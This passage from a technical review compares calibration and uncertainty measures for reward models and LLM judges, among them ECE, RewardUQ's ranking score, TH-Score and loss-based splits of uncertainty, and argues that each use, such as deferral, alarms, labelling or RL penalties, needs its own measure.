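The score's built-in penalty for confident errors may not match the loss those errors cause a user. At 80% accuracy, one confident error cancels about 2.3 confident correct predictions. In the deferral example, accepting a correct verdict saves a review worth 1, and accepting a wrong one loses 19 more than reviewing it would, so one error cancels 19 correct verdicts. The table applies both penalties to three invented reward models, each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. The company accepts confident predictions and reviews the rest.

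| Reward model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score | Saving compared with reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 600 | 50 | 0.58 | −350 |
| No uncertainty (zero-width intervals) | 800 | 200 | 0.40 | −3,000 |
| Cautious | 300 | 0 | 0.36 | +300 |

The model with the lowest ranking score is the only one that saves the company money. The score also depends on $\beta$, which the paper fixes for each method. Changing $\beta$ would move predictions between confident and unconfident without changing which ones have higher estimated uncertainty.

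The researchers tested four of the methods described earlier, using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and versions already tuned as reward models. On the two models examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all settings, ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored higher on one of the three training datasets.

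The low calibration errors are less impressive than they look. When choosing each method's settings, the researchers first discarded any with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on validation data, so the methods had already passed a calibration test. The smaller models' probabilities also clustered around 0.5, which keeps ECE low, just as a model that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

*RewardUQ* did not test whether any of its measures predicts results in use. The researchers say they left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of training a policy. They argue that identifying good estimates in isolation is a more reliable foundation than running expensive end-to-end comparisons. This is reasonable only if the isolated measures reflect how well the estimates work in each use, and the example of the three reward models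 shows that the ranking score may not.

### A score for confident verdicts

Tian and colleagues objected that ECE averages over all levels of confidence, when a pipeline may accept only the verdicts that a judge is most sure about. They proposed TH-Score, which considers only verdicts within $\epsilon$ points of either end of a confidence scale from 0 to 100. If these make up $q$ percent of all verdicts and have an accuracy of $a$, then

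$$\text{TH-Score} = \big(e^{\,a-0.5} - 1\big)\,q$$

The default is $\epsilon = 10$, so the range covers confidence above 90 or below 10. At the low end, the score moves in the wrong direction. A wrong verdict with a confidence of 5 lowers the score, even though the low confidence correctly indicated that the verdict was likely to be wrong.

Unlike ECE, TH-Score takes into account how many verdicts a user could accept. Two ways of measuring DeepSeek-R1's confidence on JudgeBench had almost the same ECE, 7.2 points for repeated samples and 6.8 for token probability, but their TH-Scores were 17.9 and 3.0.

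TH-Score can favour the overconfidence it is meant to detect. Take two judges that are each right 80% of the time. One always states a confidence of 95, so its score is $(e^{0.3}-1) \times 100 = 35$. The other states 95 for half of its verdicts and 65 for the rest, and is right on 95% and 65% of them respectively. This second judge is perfectly calibrated but scores only $(e^{0.45}-1) \times 50 = 28$.

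This happens because confident verdicts raise the score whenever they are right more than half the time, while the company in the deferral example needs 95% accuracy for accepting a verdict to be worthwhile. In Tian and colleagues' results with $\epsilon = 5$, the highest-scoring judge was right on every verdict in the range, which held 37% of the pairs. With $\epsilon = 10$, the range held 69% of the pairs, and the judge was right on 91% of the verdicts. Its TH-Score rose from 12.1 to 17.5, but for every 1,000 pairs, the company would have saved 374 by accepting the verdicts in the narrower range and lost about 580 by accepting those in the wider one.

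The researchers suggest choosing an $\epsilon$ that leaves most models with many verdicts in the range. That makes models easier to compare, but users need a range that suits their own costs. The printed results also contain errors, since they are about half of what the formula gives and two tables disagree about which model got the top score. A user would learn more from the formula's two inputs, the share of verdicts above a chosen threshold and the accuracy of those verdicts, than from the combined score.

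### Different uses favour different uncertainties

Both papers look for one score by which to rank all judges or methods, but Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no single measure of uncertainty can be best for every purpose. They split total uncertainty into label disagreement and ignorance, and show that all three can be measured with different loss functions. With log loss, ignorance is the mutual information defined earlier. With zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top choice is right, ignorance is the expected gain in accuracy from learning which plausible version of the model is correct.

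These two kinds of ignorance can differ. If half of the plausible versions of a judge give response A a 0.6 probability of being better and half give it 0.95, the mutual information is 0.14 bits, but the zero-one ignorance is 0 because every version picks A.

The researchers compared the measures in three uses:

- **Abstaining on hard cases.** They prove that the best order is by expected loss, so a model should abstain where total uncertainty is highest, measured with the same loss that evaluates the remaining predictions. Tests with a random forest that classified types of forest cover agreed.
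- **Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** They trained networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs and mixed in images from three other datasets. Mutual information separated the two groups best with all three uncertainty methods. For ensembles and the CIFAR-100 photographs, its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.76 for zero-one ignorance.
- **Choosing labels.** Zero-one ignorance gave the lowest error for a given number of labels on handwritten digits and medical images.

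The result about abstaining applies to judges that defer to a reviewer, as long as the reviewer is always right. However, the choice of loss makes no difference when a judge compares two responses. With only two possible labels, all three of the paper's measures of total uncertainty rise as the averaged probability approaches 0.5, so they rank the cases in the same order. The choice could matter for a judge that assigns one of several grades.

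The result about unfamiliar inputs is harder to transfer. A policy under training drifts towards responses that its reward model overrates, and these may be much more familiar than photographs from another dataset. Hofman and colleagues warn that the best measure can depend on the kind of shift.

When choosing which pairs to label, the ignorance measure matters even with two responses. Selecting by zero-one ignorance would skip the pair with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95. That makes sense for a judge that only has to pick the winner, but less sense for a reward model whose score gaps affect how a policy trains. In the later *probly* comparison, picking by total uncertainty usually beat picking by ignorance, which is another reason not to treat this result as settled.

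### Matching measures to uses

The most direct way to evaluate calibration scores would be to use many judges for the same purpose and see whether the better-calibrated ones gave better results. Malik and colleagues ran this kind of test for accuracy. The evidence on calibration comes from experiments that measured both calibration and usefulness for a handful of judges or methods.

Most of these experiments are evidence against using ECE to judge how useful an uncertainty estimate is. In *SCOPE* and in Osband and colleagues' tests, the option with the lower ECE was less useful, and Gleave and Irving's well-calibrated ensembles chose examples to label no better than chance. Zhou and Biyik's method is an exception, since it had a low ECE and learned efficiently from labels.

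These results make sense given what each use requires. The table lists, for each use, the property that matters, what a low ECE on an ordinary test set would show about it, and a measure that would track it more directly.

| Use | Property needed | What a low ECE shows | Measure that would track it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring a fixed number of verdicts | Likelier errors ranked first, especially those the reviewer would correct | Nothing about the order | Errors corrected per 100 reviews |
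| Deferring when costs are known | Calibration near the cost threshold | The average loss is at most 2 × ECE × the payoff range, on similar cases | Decision loss at that threshold |
| Deferring under a cap on errors | Ranking, plus a labelled sample that resembles later cases | Nothing about how many verdicts the cap allows | Share of verdicts accepted, and their error rate on fresh labels |
| Raising a fixed number of alarms | Bad outputs ranked at the very top | Almost nothing when bad outputs are rare | True positive rate at the chosen false positive rate |
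| Raising alarms when costs are known | Calibration near the threshold, at the real base rate | A limit on the loss that is usually too loose to help | Total cost of misses and false alarms at that threshold |
| Choosing cases to label | An estimate of the judge's ignorance | Nothing, because it doesn't separate ignorance from disagreement | Joint log loss, and improvement per label compared with random choice |
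| Best-of-n with an uncertainty penalty | Correct order among the top candidates, and uncertainties in the right proportions | Nothing about the candidates that compete for first place | True quality of the selected response as $n$ grows |
| Reinforcement learning with an uncertainty penalty | Separated scores and well-proportioned uncertainties on the policy's own responses | Nothing about responses that the policy learns to write later | True quality during training, and correlation between uncertainty and error on new responses |
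| Cautious optimization with a guarantee | Intervals that contain the true quality of the responses the optimizer selects | Nothing, because it doesn't test intervals | Coverage on the selected responses |
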